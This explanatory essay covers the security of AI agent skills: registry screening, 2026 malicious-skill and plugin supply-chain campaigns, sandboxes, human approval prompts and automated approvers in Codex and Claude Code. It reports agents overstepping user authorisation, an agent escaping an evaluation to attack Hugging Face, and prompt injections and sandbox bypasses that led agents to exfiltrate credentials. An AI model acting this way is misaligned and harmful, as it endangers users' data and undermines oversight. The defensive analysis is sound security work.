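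The argument for this arrangement can hold even if reviewers miss some problems. An established publisher would lose far more from one discovered theft than it could gain. Every customer also receives the same file, so the first person to find a problem can warn the others. The distributor can then withdraw the program, the authority that certified the publisher can revoke the certificate, and victims can sue. A new European Union directive extends strict liability for defective products to software released from 9 December 2026.

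Withdrawing a harmful program quickly can keep the damage small even when the review fails. Suppose 10,000 people would install a program at a steady rate over 100 days. If the distributor withdraws it after two days, only 200 of them will have installed it.

Limits on what software can do while it runs can also make it less useful. In 2014, the company Panic removed its code editor, Coda, from Apple's Mac App Store because it could not get the editor to work well in the sandbox that the store required. In the paired test of PACE, agents completed half as many tasks on one benchmark when the checks were on. If a publisher is honest and competent, users get little protection in return for these drawbacks.

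This is a good argument for software from established companies, but attackers have compromised even their releases. In 2017, attackers got malicious code into CCleaner, a cleaning tool, and about 2.27 million people used the affected version. In 2020, up to 18,000 organisations installed a compromised update from the software company SolarWinds. Both releases carried valid signatures because the attackers had changed the software before the publisher signed it. Desktop computers also do not rely entirely on checks before installation, since antivirus software watches programs as they run.

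The argument is much weaker for skill registries, where authors have less to lose. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found that two registries, SkillsDirectory and OpenClaw's ClawHub, let people publish with a GitHub account. These accounts are free, and an author who loses one can open another. A third registry, Skills.sh, does not authenticate publishers, and it lists a skill once someone installs it with the registry's own tool while usage reporting is on. The EU directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business, which probably covers most skills.

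### Signed controls and sandboxed applets

Browser makers tried both signatures and sandboxes in the 1990s. Microsoft relied on signatures for ActiveX controls, which were ordinary Windows programs that a web page could offer to install. Internet Explorer supported them from 1996. The browser showed the publisher's name and asked the user whether to install the control. If the user accepted, the control had full local access. Java applets ran in a sandbox that kept them away from the user's files and let them contact only the server they came from. They needed no signature, because the user did not have to trust the author.

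In 1996, a programmer named Fred McLain published an ActiveX control called Exploder, which shut down the visitor's computer. He had signed it with a valid certificate from VeriSign, a company that vouched for publishers' identities. VeriSign revoked the certificate, although the signature had correctly identified McLain as the author.

Controls written in good faith caused problems for longer than malicious ones. Once a user had installed a control, other websites could often call it too, so a flaw in one company's signed control exposed every machine that had it. Microsoft responded with the "kill bit", a setting it distributed through Windows updates to stop Internet Explorer from loading a particular control.

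Researchers at Princeton found ways out of Java's sandbox in 1996, and by 2012 attackers were exploiting flaws in the Java browser plugin on a large scale. The sandbox was also too restrictive for many useful programs, so from 1997 signed applets could get wider access.

Mainstream browsers have since dropped both technologies. They now run web page code in their own sandbox whoever wrote it, which is closer to the original Java approach. This may be partly because one fix to a sandbox protects against every program that runs in it, while a kill bit disables one control. But desktop programs kept the signing model because many need access to the user's files. A file-organising skill also needs that access, which makes it more like a desktop program than an applet.

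### Approving code that stays on the author's server

Alexa skills are voice apps for Amazon's assistant and are unrelated to agent skills. Amazon reviews each one before listing it, but its code often runs on a server that the developer controls. *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (2021), by Christopher Lentzsch and colleagues, examined 90,194 of these skills. According to Koc and colleagues' summary, the study found weak vetting, publisher names that anyone could choose, incomplete disclosure of permissions, and changes to the server code after approval.

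Lentzsch and colleagues demonstrated that a developer could change an Alexa skill's behaviour after approval without another review. They did not measure how many developers had done so with bad intent. An Alexa skill can't open files on the user's computer, so a malicious one mostly has to persuade people to reveal information. An agent skill that fetches instructions from its author's website can also behave differently after approval, but it has access to far more.

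### From upload to verdict on ClawHub

ClawHub has the best-documented review of any skill registry. Koc and colleagues describe these steps:

1. An author uploads a skill as a folder or links to its source.
2. Static rules search the files for dangerous patterns, such as exposed passwords or commands that delete files.
3. VirusTotal, a service that combines about 70 antivirus engines, checks the files and web addresses against records of known malware.
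4. SkillSpector, NVIDIA's scanner, looks for risks in the instructions and declared capabilities, such as more authority than the skill needs.
5. A language model in a system called ClawScan weighs these findings together with the skill's origin, its metadata and any moderation history. It rates the skill clean, suspicious or malicious.
6. The registry adds a summary called a skill card and publishes the skill.

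The design also includes a signature after the skill card, but ClawHub had not implemented it when Koc and colleagues wrote. A malicious verdict blocks downloads. A suspicious verdict means the user should look more closely before trusting the skill, which leaves much of the final decision to the user.

The researchers took a snapshot of the latest public version of 67,453 skills on 31 May 2026. More than a third were in the suspicious category:

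| ClawScan verdict | Skills | Flagged by VirusTotal | Flagged by static rules | Flagged by SkillSpector | No scanner flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 (61.9%) | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 (37.8%) | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 (0.3%) | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

The scanners rarely agreed on which skills to flag. Of the 35,600 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of all those scanned. Koc and colleagues conclude that no single scanner should decide whether to allow a skill.

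Much of this disagreement arises because SkillSpector flags so many skills. It flagged 48.7% of them, compared with 7.7% for VirusTotal and 6.6% for the static rules, so most of its flags could not have matched another scanner's. It also flagged 79% of the skills that the static rules flagged, which is a fair amount of agreement. VirusTotal and the static rules are a better comparison because they flag at similar rates, and they mostly flagged different skills. Of the 9,073 skills that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only 586, or 6.5%.

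The skills that ClawScan rated malicious show why a registry might want several kinds of evidence. VirusTotal flagged 150 of these 206 skills, probably because they contained known malware, and SkillSpector flagged 14. Another 50 were not flagged by any scanner, so ClawScan must have relied on their origin and moderation history. A registry that used SkillSpector alone would have missed 192 of the 206 and held up a third of the skills that ClawScan rated clean.

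ClawScan rated a skill for controlling Roku television devices as suspicious even though a known OpenClaw maintainer had published it. The skill was genuine, but it also accepted commands through channels that its documentation did not clearly disclose. Some malicious verdicts enforce the registry's policy rather than indicate a threat to the user. One skill was rated malicious because it openly promoted ways to get around websites' protections against bots.

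All these verdicts are automated. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of them, and SkillSpector also uses a language model, so agreement between the two may come from tendencies that language models share. Koc and colleagues warn against treating the labels as ground truth and do not present the 206 as an estimate of how many malicious skills exist. They say people have confirmed some of the malicious skills, but they have not released those labels. All the researchers work for the foundation behind OpenClaw or for NVIDIA, so they were partly assessing their own tools.

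In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) scanned about 134,000 skills from ClawHub, Skills.sh and a third marketplace, LobeHub. Human reviewers then examined 359 that the paper's detector had flagged. They confirmed 131 as malicious, about one in a thousand of the skills scanned, and classed another 80 as offensive tools. Of the 131, 82 posed as harmless skills, and most of these got past SkillSpector and Cisco's scanner. The true share of malicious skills is probably higher, because the researchers set the detector to flag only the clearest cases and did not focus on attacks in code.

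### Reading the project around a skill

Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that registries were flagging far too many harmless skills. They collected 238,180 distinct skills from ClawHub, Skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub. ClawHub's own checks flagged 46.8% of its skills, compared with 23% at Skills.sh and 6% at SkillsDirectory.

Much of that range seems to come from differences between the scanners. When the researchers ran Cisco's scanner on skills from both ClawHub and Skills.sh, it flagged 16.7% and 14.0% of them respectively, although the registries' own rates differed by a factor of two. The researchers also compared five tools on the same 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. Of these skills, 8,402 were flagged by at least one tool, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

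A scanner usually examines a skill by itself, but many skills are part of a larger software project. A skill that reads cloud passwords looks alarming alone and much less so inside a well-documented project for managing cloud accounts. The researchers therefore checked whether the surrounding project explained what the scanners had found:

1. They selected skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own analyser, which used GPT-5.3, had rated as high risk. This gave 8,153 pairs of a skill and the GitHub project that contained it.
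2. They left out ClawHub's skills, which had no such project to read, and skills that sat at the top level of a project.
3. They drew 3,000 of the remaining pairs at random and managed to copy 2,887 of the projects.
4. A language model read the start of the skill and of the project's main documentation, along with parts of up to three other files. It assessed whether they matched and whether the project itself looked malicious.

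Only 15 of the 2,887 pairs, or 0.52%, remained suspicious. In about 72% of the pairs, the skill's subject matched the project's at least moderately. This is good evidence that scanners raise many false alarms on skills in ordinary projects.

The 0.52% figure is a share of the skills that two tools had both flagged, so it leaves out every malicious skill that either tool missed. It also leaves out ClawHub, where researchers had found the largest known campaign. Applying it to all 238,180 skills would therefore not give a meaningful count of malicious ones.

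Even among the flagged skills, the true share of malicious ones could be higher. The model read only a few hundred lines of each project, and the attacker behind a malicious skill can also write a matching project. Two researchers checked a random sample of 20 flagged projects by hand and judged all 18 that were still available to be harmless, but that result is consistent with a true malicious rate of up to about 15%.

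The same study found a weakness that reading a skill would not reveal. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory do not keep copies of the skills they list, and their installation tools fetch each skill from its GitHub address. If the owner changes account name, a stranger may be able to claim the old name and publish something else at that address. The researchers found seven abandoned projects, the source of 121 listed skills, that were open to such a takeover. Half of the affected skills on Skills.sh had 25 or fewer downloads, but one had 2,032. The researchers reserved the account names to protect users and told the registries. They tested only projects with at least five stars, GitHub's equivalent of a "like", so they may have missed other vulnerable projects. ClawHub avoided the problem by distributing its own copies.

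### Wrong verdicts and approvals that cover the wrong thing

A review can fail because the reviewer misjudges the content. It can also judge one version correctly while the user's machine runs something else, because nothing ties the approval to the content that was reviewed. Better scanners reduce the first problem but not the second. The incidents of 2026 included both failures, and several combined them.

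**ClawHavoc (February).** Soon after OpenClaw's release, the security company Koi audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub and reported 341 as malicious, about 12%. It later raised the count to 824 as the registry grew. Many of the malicious skills led the agent or the user to install password-stealing software. Bitdefender found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analysed from the platform's first weeks, according to Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks. These are security companies' own counts, and Palo Alto Networks now sells Koi's product.

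ClawHub added its main screening, VirusTotal and ClawScan, in response to these reports. It also removed the skills from the early campaigns or marked them as malicious. In May, 0.3% of skills had a malicious verdict, far below the early figures, which suggests that the screening helped. However, the figures come from different methods, and the registry had also grown enormously, so nobody can say how much of the drop came from review.

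**Unchecked downloads (April).** OSV's *OpenClaw B-M3*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that OpenClaw could install plugins from ClawHub without enforcing a check that the downloaded files matched the registry's records. Even a correct review of a plugin would not have protected a user who received altered files. The developers fixed this in version 2026.4.8.

Unit 42 studied ClawHub from February to May and found five harmful skills that the new screening had not blocked. Two installed password-stealing software on Macs. Their text closely matched a pattern from the February campaign, yet one passed the screening and the other had no verdict. A third delivered malware from the February campaign in a form that scanners failed to process. JFrog, another security company, had publicly reported this skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May.

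The other two were financial schemes. One presented itself as an independent adviser on banks and brokerages but recommended products through links that earned its author a commission. It fetched its list of products from the author's server each time, so the author could change the recommendations after approval. The second had agents pool cryptocurrency in a scheme that favoured its operator. Conventional antivirus software isn't designed to detect bad financial advice, so a malware scan could easily pass both.

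ClawHub deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. The screening had failed mainly by misjudging evidence that was in the skills' own files. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so the five cases show that the screening had gaps but not how common they were. In the same report, Unit 42 recommends its parent company's products.

In June, the security company AIR showed that a skill can become unsafe after it passes review. It built a fake skill for designing web pages that sent agents to an outside page for setup instructions. According to The Hacker News (2026), every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe, and the maintainers of a popular collection accepted it. AIR promoted it through an Instagram advertisement. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the outside page with one that told agents to run a script. The script only reported the user's email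 address to AIR, but a real attacker could have used the same access to take files.

AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents. Nobody has confirmed that figure, and the company was launching its own managed marketplace for skills at the time. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) compared AIR's account with the records on GitHub and found the submission, the review and the skill's file. The file was still publicly available in September, three months after AIR revealed the experiment.

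Hoppe points out that the skill's instructions were what an honest author would write for a new tool. Only the address was wrong. It belonged to AIR, not to Google, whose design tool the skill claimed to use. A reviewer who checked the address's owner might have rejected the skill, so the approval was partly an error of judgement. But an honest author's page can also change after the review, and the approval covers only the skill's files. The Hacker News notes that Anthropic's documentation had already warned, for this reason, about skills that fetch outside addresses.

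**Copies that turned malicious (August)**

TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports a similar problem with skills' own files. According to the security company Zenity Labs, attackers cloned existing skills and later added code that steals credentials. By its own count, one family of skills had 1.7 million downloads, which may include repeated and automated ones.

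**September: Plugin4Shell.** Some plugin marketplaces guard against later changes by pinning each plugin to the exact version a reviewer approved. AIR reported that four coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) requested the pinned version but did not confirm that they had received it. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) explains that someone who controlled a plugin's source could therefore supply different code while the pin still looked intact. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so the code could reach existing users without them doing anything.

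This was purely a failure to tie approval to content, since it could affect even a perfectly reviewed plugin. AIR called it the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, though OpenClaw had already fixed the related fault in its own downloads. AIR had working demonstrations against all four agents and notified the companies in June. By 18 September, Anthropic and OpenAI had released fixes, but Microsoft had not. Google had discontinued Gemini CLI and advised its users to move to a newer agent.

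The danger also depends on where a plugin's source is stored. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub replied that its platform prevents the substitution, but AIR answered that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts.

An attacker would first need to control the source, either as the plugin's author or by taking over someone else's project. AIR claims that takeovers have affected 925 skills in active use, reaching 134,000 agents. Holzbauer and colleagues found only 121 exposed skills, but the two studies counted different things. AIR also has a product to sell, which it says Plugin4Shell did not affect.

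**TrojanPony (November).** A campaign that AIR named TrojanPony imitated popular skills to steal passwords from Windows computers. IT之家's *速查：专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络，超 480 个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), a Chinese news report on AIR's findings, traces the campaign back to July. The copies kept the originals' functions, so users had little reason to suspect them. AIR counted 487 affected code projects, of which 413 were surviving copies of malicious skills and 20 were legitimate developers' projects that the attackers had broken into.

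On 26 November, Skills.sh still listed one of the malicious skills with a pass from all three independent security audits. This looks like an error of judgement. Reading the surrounding project might not have helped, because a working copy of a real skill fits its documentation well. Five of the malicious projects had 2,482 stars, a count AIR suspects the attackers inflated.

### What pinning, rescanning and revocation repair

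Pinning ties approval to the exact files that were reviewed. The registry computes a fingerprint of the approved files, a short value that changes if the files change. The agent computes the fingerprint of the files it receives and refuses to load them if the two values differ. Plugin4Shell was possible because the agents skipped this comparison. A marketplace can't make the comparison for the agent because it doesn't control what happens on the user's machine.

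Rescanning helps when the evidence changes, either because a skill has new content or because scanners have learned to recognise an old attack. The two measures cover different cases:

| Case | Pinning with a check by the agent | Rescanning |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover of an abandoned project | Blocks the new content | May detect it after the change |
| Malicious code in a later version | Blocks it until someone approves that version | May detect it after release |
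| Unit 42's password-stealing skills | No help, because the approved version was harmful | Helps once scanners recognise the attack |
| AIR's changed page | No help, because the skill's files stayed the same | Helps only if the scanner also reads the page |

Red Hat's (2026) advice on securing Claude Code plugins describes updates with no version pin or fingerprint, so a user who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever its source contains at that moment. This seems to conflict with AIR's account of pinned plugins, most likely because some marketplaces pin their plugins and others do not.

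A pin covers only the files used to compute the fingerprint, not the unpinned outside packages that many skills install. It also delays security fixes until someone approves the new version. A registry that approves updates automatically avoids this delay but loses much of the protection.

If a registry rescans every skill once a week, a harmful change will go unexamined for an average of three and a half days. An agent that updates in the background may run the new version within minutes or hours. A registry that hosts its own copies can remove this delay by scanning each new version before releasing it. A registry that only lists addresses can't do this, because authors publish changes directly to users. Holzbauer and colleagues recommended that such registries distribute copies themselves.

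A registry can revoke an approval that turns out to be wrong, but deleting the skill stops only new installations. To protect existing users, the agent must also receive the revocation and disable its copy, as Internet Explorer did with the kill bit. This can fail too. In 2001, VeriSign issued two certificates in Microsoft's name to an impostor. VeriSign revoked them, but Windows could not find the revocation automatically, so Microsoft had to release an update that rejected them.

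How much harm revocation prevents depends mainly on how quickly it happens, and the registries were often slow. ClawHub still offered the skill that JFrog had reported about two months earlier, and hundreds of copies of TrojanPony's skills remained on GitHub. Deleting a skill from a user's computer may not be enough either, because some skills in the February campaign set up a scheduled task that kept contacting the attackers after the skill was gone, according to Unit 42. Revocation also cannot recover a stolen password, so the user still has to change it.

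## Sandboxes and approval prompts in use

A user who installs a password-stealing skill that a registry approved can still be safe if something stops the skill from reading the passwords or sending them anywhere. Claude Code, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and OpenClaw can all restrict an agent's commands in this way. They differ in how much they restrict by default, and in all three, some add-ons can run outside the limits.

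### Default limits in three agents

Codex is the only one of the three that starts with its sandbox on. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of June 2026, the commands Codex runs on a user's computer can by default write only to the project folder and temporary folders, and have no network access. Codex asks for approval before exceeding these limits. Its settings folder inside the project is read-only, so a command cannot loosen the rules for later commands.

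Claude Code has a similar sandbox, but it is off by default. According to Anthropic's documentation as of October 2026, sandboxed shell commands can write to the folder where the session started, a temporary folder and any folder the user has added. The list of network addresses the commands may contact starts empty. They can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and access keys, because the list of protected credentials is also empty until the user adds to it.

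Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why an agent needs limits on both network and file access. Without a network limit, a hijacked agent could send out the keys it has read. Without a file limit, it could alter the system to give itself network access.

OpenClaw's sandbox is also off by default, and its commands run without a prompt. The table compares the three products as a new user would find them:

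| | Codex | Claude Code | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | On | Off | Off |
| Approval of commands | Needed to leave the sandbox | By the user or an automatic check, depending on the plan | None |
| Network access for a command | None without approval | Whatever the account has, once the command is approved | Whatever the account has |
| Add-ons outside the command sandbox | Trusted tool servers | Local tool servers and plugins' own processes | Plugins, which run inside the controlling program |

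Users can switch off all these limits. One option in OpenAI's Codex, which has the word "dangerously" in its name, removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. In Claude Code, users can skip prompts, exempt particular commands from the sandbox, or turn off the file limits while keeping the network limits. If the sandbox can't start because a required program is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the user has set it to exit instead.

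A project downloaded from a stranger may contain its own settings files, but Claude Code ignores any setting in them that would turn off the file limits. Organisations can also require all their developers to use the sandbox.

### One command in Claude Code

Suppose a user has turned on Claude Code's sandbox and allowed sandboxed commands to run without a prompt, but approves everything else by hand. The user starts a session in the downloads folder and asks Claude to tidy it. The file organiser's script fetches its sorting rules from the author's website and then moves the files.

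1. The model proposes a shell command that starts the script. The harness finds no rule against the command, and because it will run in the sandbox, the user gets no prompt.
2. The operating system starts the script inside the sandbox. The same limits apply to any program the script starts.
3. The script has no direct route to the network. Its request goes to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each address. The author's website is not on the list, so the user gets a prompt and approves it. The script can now contact that site for the rest of the session.
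4. The script moves and deletes files in the downloads folder, which the sandbox allows.
5. One of the sorting rules puts contracts in the Documents folder. The operating system refuses, because that folder is outside the permitted area, and the command fails.
6. The model reads the error and proposes running the command again outside the sandbox. The user gets a second prompt, which labels the command as unsandboxed. If the user approves, the script runs with full local access.

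Even the first approval gives the script more access than the user may realise. After step 3, the script could send the tax returns to the author's website, because it can read them and the proxy does not normally inspect encrypted traffic.

The second prompt might not appear. If the user had earlier written a rule approving this command, the same rule approves the retry outside the sandbox. Users can disable such retries, and the contracts would then stay in the downloads folder.

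While the script is in the sandbox, the operating system enforces the limits from outside, as a reference monitor should. The weakness is that the harness decides for each command whether to use the sandbox. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* acknowledges that planted text or a tired user's click can lead the harness to run a command outside the sandbox.

### Add-ons outside the boundary

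The file organiser's script runs in the sandbox only because the model starts it as a shell command. Local tool servers do not start this way, and neither do hooks, which are commands the harness runs automatically at set points. In Claude Code, both run with the user's full access, as do the background processes that some plugins start. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, so blocking sandboxed commands from reading a password file does not block the file-reading tool.

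Codex also runs trusted tool servers outside its sandbox, because they often need to connect to other applications. It always asks for approval before calling a tool that is marked as destructive, but the tool's author supplies that mark, and a hostile author could leave it out, just as a skill's author can leave a permission out of a manifest. According to OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol*, users can turn off a tool server that came with a plugin, or require approval for particular tools.

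For these add-ons, review before installation remains the main protection unless the user isolates the whole agent. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* compares several ways to do this. A program called the sandbox runtime applies the same operating-system limits to all of Claude Code, including its hooks and tool servers. A container gives the agent its own view of files and network, and a virtual machine also gives it a separate operating system. Anthropic considers the shell sandbox alone insufficient for an agent that works unattended.

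Keeping an agent entirely inside a sandbox can be hard, as Anthropic found with Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. The first version ran entirely in a virtual machine that had access only to the folders the user had chosen. If the virtual machine failed to start, the product was unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal.

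Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine. They had been hard to audit there and tended to break when the machine was updated, and some needed databases on the user's own computer. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which ones to allow. The virtual machine no longer contains these servers, so the only control left is the decision whether to allow them.

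### When users approve nearly everything

Before Claude Code had a sandbox, it relied on asking users for approval. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of the prompts. By August 2026, users were approving 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate does not by itself show that people have stopped reading, since a careful user will approve 97 of 100 requests if 97 are harmless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they evidently read some of what they are shown.

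Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts.

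I trust the decline more than the exact percentages. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. But they knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic designed the study and sells the automatic approver that the study supports.

Users read approval prompts less carefully over time because each prompt interrupts the task, and careful reading almost always leads to the same answer as approving at once. A user who has approved 50 harmless commands has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. The user then approves a dangerous command just as quickly, so the prompt fails to catch it.

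Some users also lack the knowledge to judge a command, however carefully they read it. Anthropic gave this as a reason for putting Cowork in a virtual machine. Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. This might suit someone who watches closely, but interrupting the agent can't reverse the leak of a password that has already left the computer.

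Sandboxes reduce the number of approval prompts because the agent does not need permission for commands that stay within the sandbox's limits. In Anthropic's internal use, the number of prompts fell by 84%. At that rate, a developer who used to get 100 prompts a day would get 16. People probably read 16 prompts more carefully than 100, but Anthropic did not report whether they do.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and only 720 would have needed a person's approval to leave it. At ten seconds each, those approvals would take two hours.

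### Software that approves for the user

Both companies now offer to send these requests to another language model instead of the user. In Codex, this option is called Auto-review. In the sample of 10,000 actions, the reviewing model approved 713 of the 720 requests. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Trębacz and colleagues report that sessions stopped for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval.

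Claude Code's version is called auto mode, and from 14 August 2026 Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it handles an action:

1. Simple rules allow actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and edits to files inside the project.
2. A language model, called the classifier, looks at everything else and gives a quick yes-or-no answer. Anthropic tuned it to block when in doubt.
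3. If the quick answer is to block, the model considers the same action again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
4. After a block, the agent looks for a safer method. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to take over.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, the web pages and files the agent has read, or the results of earlier tool calls. This design avoids the problem in METR's experiment, where planted text misled the model that rated each action. A separate check scans incoming material for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

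In Anthropic's tests, adding the second stage interrupted people less but let through more overeager actions, in which the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The first stage's quick answer alone would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, which the company treats as harmless. With the second stage, this false alarm rate fell to 0.4%, but the share of real overeager actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%.

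The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" some work without meaning to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

The next table gives the share of dangerous actions that got through in the companies' own tests. The tests used different actions, so only the first two rows are directly comparable.

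| Approver | Dangerous actions | Share let through |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | Planted commands (1,053) | 86% |
| Claude Code auto mode | The same planted commands | 11% |
| Claude Code auto mode | Real overeager actions (52) | 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode | Synthetic attempts to send data out (1,000) | 5.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections, three types of attack | 0.7% |

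The first two rows also show that the testers would have added little as a second check, since they refused only six of the 116 planted commands that auto mode missed. However, Anthropic says that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The last row leaves out some attacks. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering, Auto-review let through 9.8% of the injected actions. They attribute the extra misses mainly to actions that were not serious enough to block, and say researchers often agreed with the decision to allow them.

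Outside testers at Apollo Research also spent two weeks attacking auto mode by inserting actions into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%, counting both the attacks Apollo had shared with Anthropic and those Apollo had withheld.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection at Anthropic's request, running each of 72 scenarios ten times. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with no approver, so auto mode had very few attacks to stop. The effect of an approver is clearer for GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, where 19% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the 5.8% figure may be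 out of date.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. A model also graded the harm.

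Repeated attempts make it more likely that a harmful action will get past an approver, just as repeated submissions make it more likely that something harmful will get past a registry's review. If an approver misses 11% of harmful actions, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts gets through is about 30%. Real attempts would probably resemble each other, so the chance could be lower, but the risk is a good reason to stop the agent after repeated denials, as both companies do.

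Auto-review checks only requests to leave the sandbox, so an agent could delete everything in the project folder without a review. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless, and that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer. They do not expect this kind of system to offer firm guarantees.

### Boundaries that failed

Anthropic has described several failures in its own products. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that had a common cause. Claude Code processed some of a downloaded project's files before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so code in a hostile project could run before the user answered. Users had assumed that nothing could run until they confirmed their trust. Anthropic changed Claude Code to wait for the user's answer before processing those files.

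In Cowork, the boundary was a list of approved network addresses. The list had to include Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could get the agent to upload the user's documents to an attacker's account on that service. The filter allowed the upload, as designed, because the destination was on the list. Anthropic now also checks that each request to the service belongs to the user's own session.

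In a third case, an internal exercise from February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send stored credentials to an outside address. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, a check based on the user's intentions gave no reason to block it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file or network access would have helped.

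Anthropic noticed that the well-tested parts of its sandboxes, such as the software that runs virtual machines, had held, while the parts it wrote itself had failed. This is a reason to review a sandbox and its settings as carefully as any add-on. Until a recent version of Claude Code, for instance, a project's settings file could re-enable retries outside the sandbox after the user had disabled them.

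The boundary around a developer's own tests can also fail, and the failure can harm people outside the organisation that set it up. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an evaluation and attacked Hugging Face.

These cases don't show how often containment works. Blocked actions usually produce error messages and don't make the news, and neither company has published the number of runs in which its boundaries held. Researchers found the failures in Claude Code and Cowork by looking for weaknesses, so those cases give little idea of how often real attackers succeed.

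Any of these boundaries can fail, so someone needs to be able to notice a failure and stop the agent. Isolation can make this harder. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams found that their attack-detection software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

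### Blocked work and restored access

Some ordinary tools do not work inside Claude Code's sandbox. Docker, which developers use to run software in containers, is incompatible with it. Most database programs fail because they don't send their traffic through the proxy. On a Mac, one common way of sending code to a shared server also fails. The usual remedy is to exempt the tool from the sandbox, which means it runs with the user's full access.

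Exemptions can weaken a sandbox more than the user intends. If a user exempts a script inside the project folder, the agent can edit the script from within the sandbox and then run it outside the sandbox. Approving a large site that hosts many people's files can also open a way to send data out, as it did in Cowork.

Stronger boundaries take more effort to set up. Anthropic rates the shell sandbox as minimal effort on a Mac, a container as medium to high, and a virtual machine as high. The shell sandbox does not run directly on Windows, so Windows users need a Linux environment, a container or a virtual machine. A session on Anthropic's servers needs no setup, but it can only work on files that are there too, so it would be little use for organising files on the user's computer.

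Claude Code can let a sandboxed command use an access key without exposing the key to it. The command gets a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real key only in requests to approved addresses. But the user has to configure this for each credential, and on a Mac it works only for some of them.

Many users avoid sandboxes and approval prompts by restoring full access. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approval prompts switched off. By June 2026, about half of the active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules covered every program in a particular programming language, which is almost the same as approving everything. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit among a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff.

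Auto mode ignores these very broad rules while it is on, because they would let commands skip the classifier. It can therefore restore some protection for people who had given up on prompts, the group Anthropic says it is meant for. OpenAI describes stricter rules for its own employees' use of Codex. It requires the sandbox, blocks some network destinations and requires approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar one. People using an agent at home have no administrator to impose such rules, and they can turn off the limits whenever a task fails.
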